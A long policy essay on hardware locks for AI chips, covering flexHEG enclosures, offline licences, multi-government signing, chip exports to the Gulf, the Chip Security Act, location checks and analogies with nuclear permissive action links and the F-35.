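A captor may want the AI models at a site as well as the chips. Under the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor encrypts model weights before they leave the enclosure, using the public key of a particular approved device so that only that device can decrypt them. A host that seized the site's disks or tapped its cables would get unreadable data, and breaking into an enclosure should erase the key inside it.

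Petrie and colleagues think this could let a developer place a powerful model in a less trusted country, where the host could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. But encryption would not stop a captor from using the model in place. As long as the chips have valid licences, they will decrypt the weights internally and run the model for whoever controls the site.

Weights are also harder to protect than computing power, because a captor needs only one copy. If a model occupies 100 chips, a site with 100,000 chips might hold hundreds of copies. The captor could ruin dozens of them while learning to get past the enclosures and still extract one intact. If each enclosure took a day to defeat, most of the site's computing power would be protected for years, but the weights might be protected for only a few months.

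Communication between devices creates another weakness. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne outline, each device uses one key for everything it sends to the others in its group. They acknowledge that breaking into one device could therefore expose data from every device that sends to it.

The encryption itself takes fairly little computing power. On an H100, encrypting traffic to the wider network would take an estimated 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the fast links between chips would take an estimated 3%. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's own memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

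Nvidia already offers part of this under the name confidential computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it did not yet work across multiple chips in April 2026, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of them. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim the system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

### Who signs the licences

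*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through licensed computing, identifies a political problem in that whoever holds the signing key that the chips trust has the real authority over them. Several parties could share the key, or a regulator or an independent escrow agent could hold it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already suggested that chips should periodically need new compliance firmware approved by several parties.

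Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need the signature of every government in a group, of a majority, or of any one member. If one signature is enough, no single foreign government can shut down a host's chips, but a host that belongs to the group can seize the chips and license itself. If every member must sign, an accident that keeps one government from signing can stop everyone's chips.

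Suppose that five governments sign daily licences and that each independently fails to respond on 1% of days. If all five must sign, renewal fails on about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. If any three signatures are enough, renewal fails on about one day in 100,000. The second figure is too optimistic, because a diplomatic crisis or a network attack could stop several governments from responding at once. A majority rule would still be much more reliable than unanimity.

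A thief with enough of the keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends storing backups in different places and using different keys for different batches, so that one theft does not unlock every chip. His off-switches have the public key built into the circuit, which prevents a captor from substituting its own. This presumably also prevents the authorities from retiring a stolen key without replacing the chips.

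Sharing the licensing key among five governments would achieve little if one company could still sign firmware that ignored the licences, because the government with power over that company could bypass the shared key. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that changes to the rules on the chip also require approval from several key states or a large majority of all participants.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control of training runs as speculative, its lowest category, and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, choose the signatories or proceed if a signatory does not respond.

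### How much work a seized site could still do

A licence that the captor can't renew still has time left on it. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and assume that it uses 40% of that capacity in practice:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

If the host seizes the site at a random moment, half the licence period remains on average. A 30-day licence would leave 15 days, enough for about 5 × 10^25 operations, while a one-day licence would leave 12 hours, enough for about 1.7 × 10^24.

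The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. The seized site would perform that many operations in just under three days.

| Time between renewals | Average work left | Average as a multiple of the EU threshold | Work left just after a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
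| 3 days | 5.2 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The last column is probably the better guide, because a government that plans a seizure can wait until the licences have just been renewed. The 90-day row is relevant because Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a flexHEG might have to update its firmware to keep working. If that were the only time limit, a captor could do a very large amount of training before the chips stopped.

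These totals would be higher if the chips slowed down on expiry instead of stopping. The site would take about 290 days to do another 10^25 operations at 1% of normal speed, or about two weeks at 20%.

The threshold is a legal presumption, and a model just below it is not necessarily safe. Some researchers have recommended raising it to 10^26, which a site with a fresh 30-day licence could still barely reach. A captor might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could finish a nearly complete training run or use the remaining licence time to run a model already at the site.

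All this favours short licences, but they cause more downtime when renewal fails for innocent reasons. If a technical fault stopped renewals for three days, one-day licences would leave the whole site idle for an average of two and a half days. With 30-day licences, there is a 90% chance that the site would not stop at all, and the average downtime would be less than four hours.

Operators could renew early to keep a reserve, but a captor could use it too. A site that always has at least three days of licensed work can survive any three-day failure, but anyone who seizes it also gets at least three days of work. The chip cannot distinguish an honest operator with a broken connection from a government that has cut the connection on purpose.

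Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Judged by the EU threshold, three days seems a reasonable compromise for a site of this size. A site with ten times as many chips would reach the threshold in about seven hours, so even one-day licences would be too long.

Cutting the power could reduce what a captor gets, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off. If the staff shut the site down before they left, the host would find chips with no allowance left, although in the firmware version any unused licences stored on the chips would still work. But an ordinary power cut would have the same effect. After a blackout, a site with embedded off-switches would need new licences for every chip, so the host would depend on foreign signatories to restart its own data centre.

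### What engineers had built by late 2026

The parts that would have to withstand a captor are the least developed.

| Proposal | Stage of development | What its proponents concede or assume about physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licences in firmware | Published design; the H100 appears to have the main security features it needs | Possible, but perhaps hard to repeat on thousands of chips |
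| Slowing a chip through its memory | Simulation | Assumes that nobody can alter the chip |
| Embedded off-switches | Published design | Main target is a non-state group; stopping a state is a more ambitious goal |
| FlexHEG | Early prototype | States can probably defeat today's best enclosures |
| Encrypted model weights | Commercial product with limited coverage | Nvidia's product made no claim to stop sophisticated tampering as of 2025 |
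| Licences signed by several governments | Concept only | Depends on the lock that checks the signatures |

A team demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding that month. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post apparently from early 2026, reports that no flexHEG projects were then active. The post attributes this to weak commercial incentives, since hardware security costs a lot and may earn little. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on physical protection. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, describes physical tests of a self-destruct response on an older data-centre chip, with mixed results.

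Money and cooperation from chipmakers could speed up development. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one retrofitted version of a flexHEG in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

Locks built into the chip would take longer to have an effect, because old chips remain useful for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. The forum post's estimate for fully tamper-proof chips is roughly 2032 to 2037, assuming ample funding and help from chipmakers.

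## American chips abroad and the disputes over remote off-switches

American companies are sending large numbers of AI chips abroad, and Washington keeps some control over them through export licences, American operators, location checks and the hosts' need for newer chips. Gulf governments have accepted such conditions to get the chips. No published account describes a licence lock in use at a foreign data centre, but China has treated even the possibility of an off-switch as a threat, and some European politicians have had similar fears about American fighter jets.

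### Who owns the chips in the Gulf

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest such site outside the United States. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, the Emirati company leading the project, so the government might not need troops to take over the site.

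The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts should start running that year. *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* (Telecompaper) reported that by early December Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings for this stage and was starting to commission them. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was also nearly ready.

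Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Other Emirati firms also have their own chips. *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (CairoScene, August 2026) reported on one such purchase.

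In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia has described an agreement to install 400,000 to 600,000 more chips in the kingdom over three years, according to National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. The individual projects are smaller:

- Systems using chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, were running by the end of August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.
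- In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.
- The cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

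One American company may therefore be renting chips from the Saudi state, while another may own chips inside an Emirati building. A lock that benefited the chips' owner would benefit the host at some sites and a foreign company at others.

These sites are large enough to be worth seizing. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts Humain's 84 megawatts at about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power about 64,000 chips, and five gigawatts could power 1.6 million. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can each do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in training. At 40% of that speed, 64,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under two days.

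The war with Iran has made a single large campus less attractive to the UAE. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites because Iran had named the campus as a target. This is a problem for proposals to consolidate compute in the few large sites that inspectors would prefer, since a host that fears missiles has good reason to disperse it. Dispersal would also reduce what a captor gains by seizing any one site, but this hardly matters if the captor is the national government, which can seize them all.

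### What the Gulf security terms cover

The US government has published only parts of its security terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE and that the agreement had strong guarantees against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips, or access to them, to anyone the United States has not approved. In November 2025 his department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in July 2026 the United States cleared the UAE to buy advanced chips in bulk, after the country had helped it in the war.

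These terms mainly cover companies that leak chips or rent them to the wrong customer. Neither government has publicly explained what would happen if the UAE itself took over a site, and no term made public so far appears to let the United States turn the chips off.

An earlier deal gives some idea of the available remedies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted area for the chips. Damages might well deter a company that does business around the world. But a government that had decided to seize billions of dollars' worth of chips could accept the damages as a cost, and its troops could enter the inner vault too.

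Other American controls also need the host's cooperation. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rule on renting chips remotely that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, about 760 H100 chips under the department's formula. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Nvidia reportedly also demands customer lists before it allocates chips and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, but it could not do so if a government refused it access to the site.

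The strongest leverage over a host government is probably the supply of future chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's AI plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. A Gulf government that seized a site could expect to get no more American chips, and the ones it had would be out of date within a few years. This should deter a government that wants a lasting AI industry, but it would do much less to deter one that wants a few weeks of computing or a copy of a model stored at the site.

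### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on all advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. In July its backers got it and two related bills into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three.

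On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them to the final defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says his approval was the last one needed. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the act offered in the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Any of these could qualify:

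- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular confirmation that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another body the department considers reliable
- location checks that use signals between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that gives the department significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country

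The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places. This wording answers the charge that the act itself mandates an off-switch, but it does not ban off-switches. The department would keep its other export-control powers and would have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. It could later require stronger mechanisms, so a wary buyer could reasonably fear that tracking will be the first step toward an off-switch.

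The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, whereas Kennedy chose to lock American forces' weapons as well as those assigned to allies. The exemption makes sense for a law against smuggling, but it makes the checks look like distrust of foreigners.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue mainly that smuggling is already happening. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that China has repeatedly obtained advanced American chips through smuggling to train its own models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen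 Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### What a location check can establish

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

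The software uses data from the servers and the time that signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and gets the answer *t* milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be at most

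100 × *t* kilometres away.

An answer after half a millisecond means the chip is within 50 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but needs the chip's secret key to make it seem nearer.

Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays, so the result is approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the result is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily accurate enough to show that a chip in Abu Dhabi is not in China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

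More accurate location checks would not help much against seizure by the host, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be. They would pass the check as long as the host left them connected. If the host disconnected them, Nvidia could warn Washington but could not shut the chips down.

Industry has disagreed about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his claim, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite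 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible, but Nvidia's decision to make its own tracking software compulsory supports his account.

Some buyers seem willing to accept tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He was more worried about the new licensing rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which he feared could end up "vilifying an entire region".

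### China's suspicion and Nvidia's case against off-switches

China reacted to the Chip Security Act long before the bill was close to becoming law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

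The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there was one. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion had some basis, because American researchers had published designs for off-switches, and a buyer has no easy way to prove that a chip with billions of transistors does not contain one.

On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a reply titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He was answering policymakers in Washington as much as regulators in Beijing, and he made several arguments against building in a switch:

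- A switch would be a single point of failure, and hackers or hostile states could learn to use it.
- A flaw in hardware is permanent, whereas users can often patch software.
- The US government had tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which it would hold spare keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the public did not trust it.
- Customers would lose trust in American technology. Reber compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

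The loss of trust is the hardest of these objections to answer, because it doesn't depend on how well the switch works. The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker, because Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, while a usage licence can stop a chip without revealing anything about its work.

The security argument is a serious objection to a switch that works by remote command, since anyone who learned to send the command could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. Offline licences have no stop command to steal, although someone could still steal the signing key. Nvidia already has a key of this kind for its firmware. Customers accept this risk, perhaps because they can usually decide when to install an update and because they think Nvidia has no reason to harm them, though they might not think the same of a government.

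The act's supporters can also reply that most of Reber's case does not apply to the act, because locating a chip does not require a way to shut it down. Reber accepted features such as phone-finding services because the user controls them. Fleet Intelligence was that sort of feature when customers could choose whether to install it, and its code is still public. But a cloud company that has to run it no longer has that control.

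Nvidia's position on legislation has also changed. In 2025 it lobbied successfully to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and "now" said it supported the bill.

Beijing, still hostile, denounced the three chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. American export limits and Chinese industrial policy explain much of Nvidia's lost sales in China, so those losses are poor evidence of what an off-switch by itself would cost.

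### The reported off-switch in Taiwan

The best-known report of a working remote off-switch came in May 2024, when Bloomberg wrote that the Dutch company ASML and its largest customer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, had ways to disable TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million.

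According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in an invasion. ASML told Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely, and the Dutch government ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Neither company appears to have since publicly confirmed this ability or explained how it works.

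The report is plausible because ASML already maintains the machines and sends them updates. But if invaders cut a factory's connections before anyone sent the remote command, the machines might keep working until TSMC's own staff disabled them or they needed service, which might be soon. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable" because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

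An invader could still learn to copy a machine that had been switched off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype had not yet made working chips. Dozens of intact machines would presumably have helped the team a great deal.

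Unlike China with the H20, Taiwan has not publicly objected to the reported switch, presumably because the switch is aimed at an invader. If the report is right, Taiwan's leading company can also disable the machines, so Taiwan has not given a foreign power sole control over its main industry.

The third chip bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, also covers maintenance. It would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment in China and give America's partners 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML, a Dutch firm, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the rule would give Washington considerable power over its business there.

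### Europe's fear of an F-35 off-switch

In March 2025 European governments, politicians and commentators began to worry that Washington might be able to disable the F-35, the American fighter that many NATO air forces have bought. The Trump administration had just suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that an American off-switch for the aircraft was "more than just a rumour". He added that it would be easier to ground the F-35 by withholding access to the system that pilots use to plan missions.

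Officials denied that a switch existed, and no public evidence contradicts them. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said it could use its aircraft without American approval.

The denials did not settle the matter, because the aircraft depend on American software updates, spare parts and data about enemy radars. An air force cut off from these could probably keep flying for a while, but its aircraft would become less reliable and easier to shoot down. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, mentioned possible limits on maintenance and components when he questioned whether his country should buy the F-35. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could if necessary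 "jailbreak" the aircraft's software, as people do with an iPhone. He gave no details, and an owner who did this would still need spare parts.

Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany have all bought F-35s partly to carry American nuclear bombs. They had accepted American locks on those bombs for decades, so they had no objection in principle to Washington holding a code. But the United States owns the bombs, whereas these countries had paid for the aircraft and might need them to defend themselves when Washington disagreed. A Gulf state that has bought its own chips is in much the same position as an F-35 owner. Chips that an American company owns in the same country are more like the bombs, and the host would have less reason to object to a lock on them.

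An assurance from the country that holds the switch cannot fully answer this objection, because buyers worry about what a later government might do. They may still accept the risk if the alternatives are worse, as Britain apparently did three months later when it chose the F-35A for its new nuclear role.

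## What carries over from bombs to chips

A nuclear bomb on an ally's air base and an AI chip in a foreign data centre could both be seized by someone other than the party that is supposed to decide how they are used. The cases otherwise differ a good deal.

| | Allied alert aircraft, 1960 | Bombs at Incirlik, 2016 | Strategic weapons in Ukraine, 1992–94 | AI chips in the Gulf, 2026 | Proposed treaty site with licences |
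|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the device | United States | United States | Disputed between Ukraine and Russia | American companies or the host's own | Usually the host's companies or government |
| Guards | One or two Americans, with host troops outside | American troops, with Turkish troops probably at the outer fence | Ukrainian troops at the warhead stores by mid-1993 at the latest | The operator, on territory the host controls | The host, with foreign inspectors watching |
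| Code-holder | None, because there was no lock | United States | Russia | None known | A regulator or several governments |
| Normal state | Armed and ready to take off | Locked in a vault | Locked | Running | Running until the licence expires |
| Effect of tampering | None | Details secret | The lock resists and raises an alert | None known | In the strongest designs, the chip erases its keys or disables itself |
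| Response the delay allows | Almost none | Soldiers retake the bomb | Governments threaten and pay | Washington stops selling chips | Other governments bargain, impose sanctions or attack the site |

A working chip is more like the aircraft that already carried their bombs in 1960 than a bomb in a vault, because a data centre in normal use already has its licences. With 100,000 chips, even three days of licensed operation is enough to reach the EU's threshold for high-impact models.

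Kennedy could lock the bombs without giving up anything he needed day to day, but chips earn money only while they run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what states might do if they could not trust the monitoring of each other's chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The chips would then be as inactive as stored bombs, but states would find this much harder to accept because the chips' owners would lose the income from running existing models.

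The value of a delay depends on what others do during it. At Incirlik the locks would have given soldiers time to retake a stolen bomb, and in Ukraine they gave Washington and Moscow time to bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. It would gather chips in declared sites partly because other countries could disable them more easily there, and a country tempted to break the treaty would know that.

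A data centre needs a large, steady supply of electricity and cooling, so another state could shut it down by damaging equipment outside the building. Unlike blowing up a nuclear store, this would not scatter radioactive material over the host's land. It would still be an attack on another country, which might be an ally or have nuclear weapons of its own.

### Wiesner's four objectives for chips

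Jerome Wiesner set out four objectives for a nuclear lock in the memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and each has a counterpart for chips.

The easiest task for permissive action links was to stop a single deranged person. At a data centre, the nearest equivalent is a rogue employee who steals chips or starts a forbidden training run. An offline licence in firmware would make the stolen chips useless once it expired, unless the thief could defeat the firmware. It would not stop the forbidden run, because the employee would be using chips with valid licences. Ordinary access controls protect better against that, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already use them widely.

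The second objective was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control. A treaty would first have to settle whose control the lock would protect. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. This resembles NATO's handover procedure, with its two separate channels, and both depend on people following the rules. Licences that needed both governments' signatures could enforce joint approval in hardware, but they are still only a concept.

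Wiesner's third objective was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis. The corresponding danger for chips is that the site's lawful operator starts a forbidden run while the inspectors are still there. A licence that only counts operations can't prevent this, because it treats all work alike. A flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with its own processor, could in principle block the run. Petrie suggests that later versions of his embedded off-switches might approve only particular models or tasks. Neither is ready, so chip designers are further from this objective than Wiesner was in 1962, when he already had equipment he thought would deter such use.

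The fourth objective was to keep a seized weapon unusable. Wiesner thought this would require the weapon to destroy itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the sealed enclosures, sets almost the same requirement, that nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device.

The memo suggests destroying the chip with nanothermite, a mixture that burns at a very high temperature. In one version, a powered circuit prevents ignition, so losing power ignites the mixture. Inspectors could destroy a site's chips as they left by cutting its power and any backup supply. But a storm or a saboteur could do the same, and it is hard to imagine a host accepting this design for chips it had paid for.

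No current design reliably meets the fourth objective against a state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic authorisation and lock themselves if tampered with, but concedes that such features are not meant to be perfectly secure. One failure could be catastrophic with bombs, whereas the damage from seized chips depends on how many the captor can unlock.

Another of Wiesner's recommendations would be easier to apply. He wanted an electronic lock built into all future weapons, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". Chipmakers could put licence circuits in every advanced chip and leave them inactive until governments agreed on how to use them. Buyers who already fear hidden off-switches, as China did with the H20, would probably distrust even an inactive one.

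### How many chips a captor can unlock

Someone who unlocks one of 50 bombs may be able to destroy a city, but someone who unlocks one of 100,000 chips gains very little. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the largest American training runs at about 100,000 chips, and argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many it can concentrate.

Suppose that a host seizes a site with 100,000 chips whose licences have run out, and that its engineers can unlock 100 chips a day. After 90 days it has 9,000 working chips, or 9%. Unlocking all of them would take 1,000 days. Most of the 9,000 have also been working for only part of that time. After *t* days, the host has had roughly

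50 × *t*² chip-days

of computing. For 90 days this is 405,000 chip-days, about as much as the whole site would do in four days.

The table assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and that the host uses 40% of that capacity. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while the EU's threshold is 10^25.

| What happens after the seizure | Chips working on day 90 | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
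|---|---|---|---|
| The chips have no lock | 100% | 7 hours | 3 days |
| The host unlocks 100 chips a day | 9% | 24 days | 76 days |
| The host unlocks nothing for 30 days, then finds a flaw shared by every chip | 100% | 30 days and 7 hours | 33 days |

A lock that limits the host to 100 chips a day therefore extends the time it needs to pass the treaty's limit from seven hours to more than three weeks. That could determine whether anyone has time to respond. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an international airport, so without the lock, the host could pass the limit before they arrived.

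Whether 9% is an acceptable loss depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the aim is to keep the host from matching the largest AI developers, 9,000 chips after three months may be tolerable. But the draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. By that standard, 9,000 unlocked chips would be a serious breach.

The engineers would probably also get faster with practice. If they doubled their rate every 30 days, they would have 21,000 chips after 90 days, or 21%.

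### A flaw shared by every chip

A flaw in the design is much more dangerous than a method that unlocks chips a few at a time, because the host could use the flaw on every chip. In the example above, a host that found such a flaw on day 30 would have done about 15 times as much computing by day 90 as one that unlocked 100 chips a day.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly distinguishes tampering with individual chips from sabotaging their production. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter or probe a single chip, but doing this to thousands would probably cost too much. Sabotage during design, manufacturing or packaging is the more serious threat because it could affect an entire production run. Accidental flaws can also affect a whole run. Researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect a program's data even from the computer's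 owner.

America's nuclear arsenal had so many types of lock and control equipment that a method of defeating one would not necessarily have worked on another. A large data centre, by contrast, may contain tens of thousands of nearly identical chips.

A host country also had little chance to practise on American bombs before seizing one, whereas a government planning to take over a data centre may be able to buy the same chips years earlier and take them apart. It could then put off expelling the inspectors until it had found a flaw, in which case the lock would not delay its use of the seized chips.

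Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of lock in each chip is a sensible defence against this. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a sabotaged batch of 1,000. For a batch of 100, the chance falls to about 10%. If all 100,000 chips at a site had the flaw, inspectors would almost certainly pick one, but they might not recognise the flaw.

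Aarne and Petrie would give outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. Sandia's experience supports this, because one specialist picked its early coded switch after the government's codebreakers had failed.

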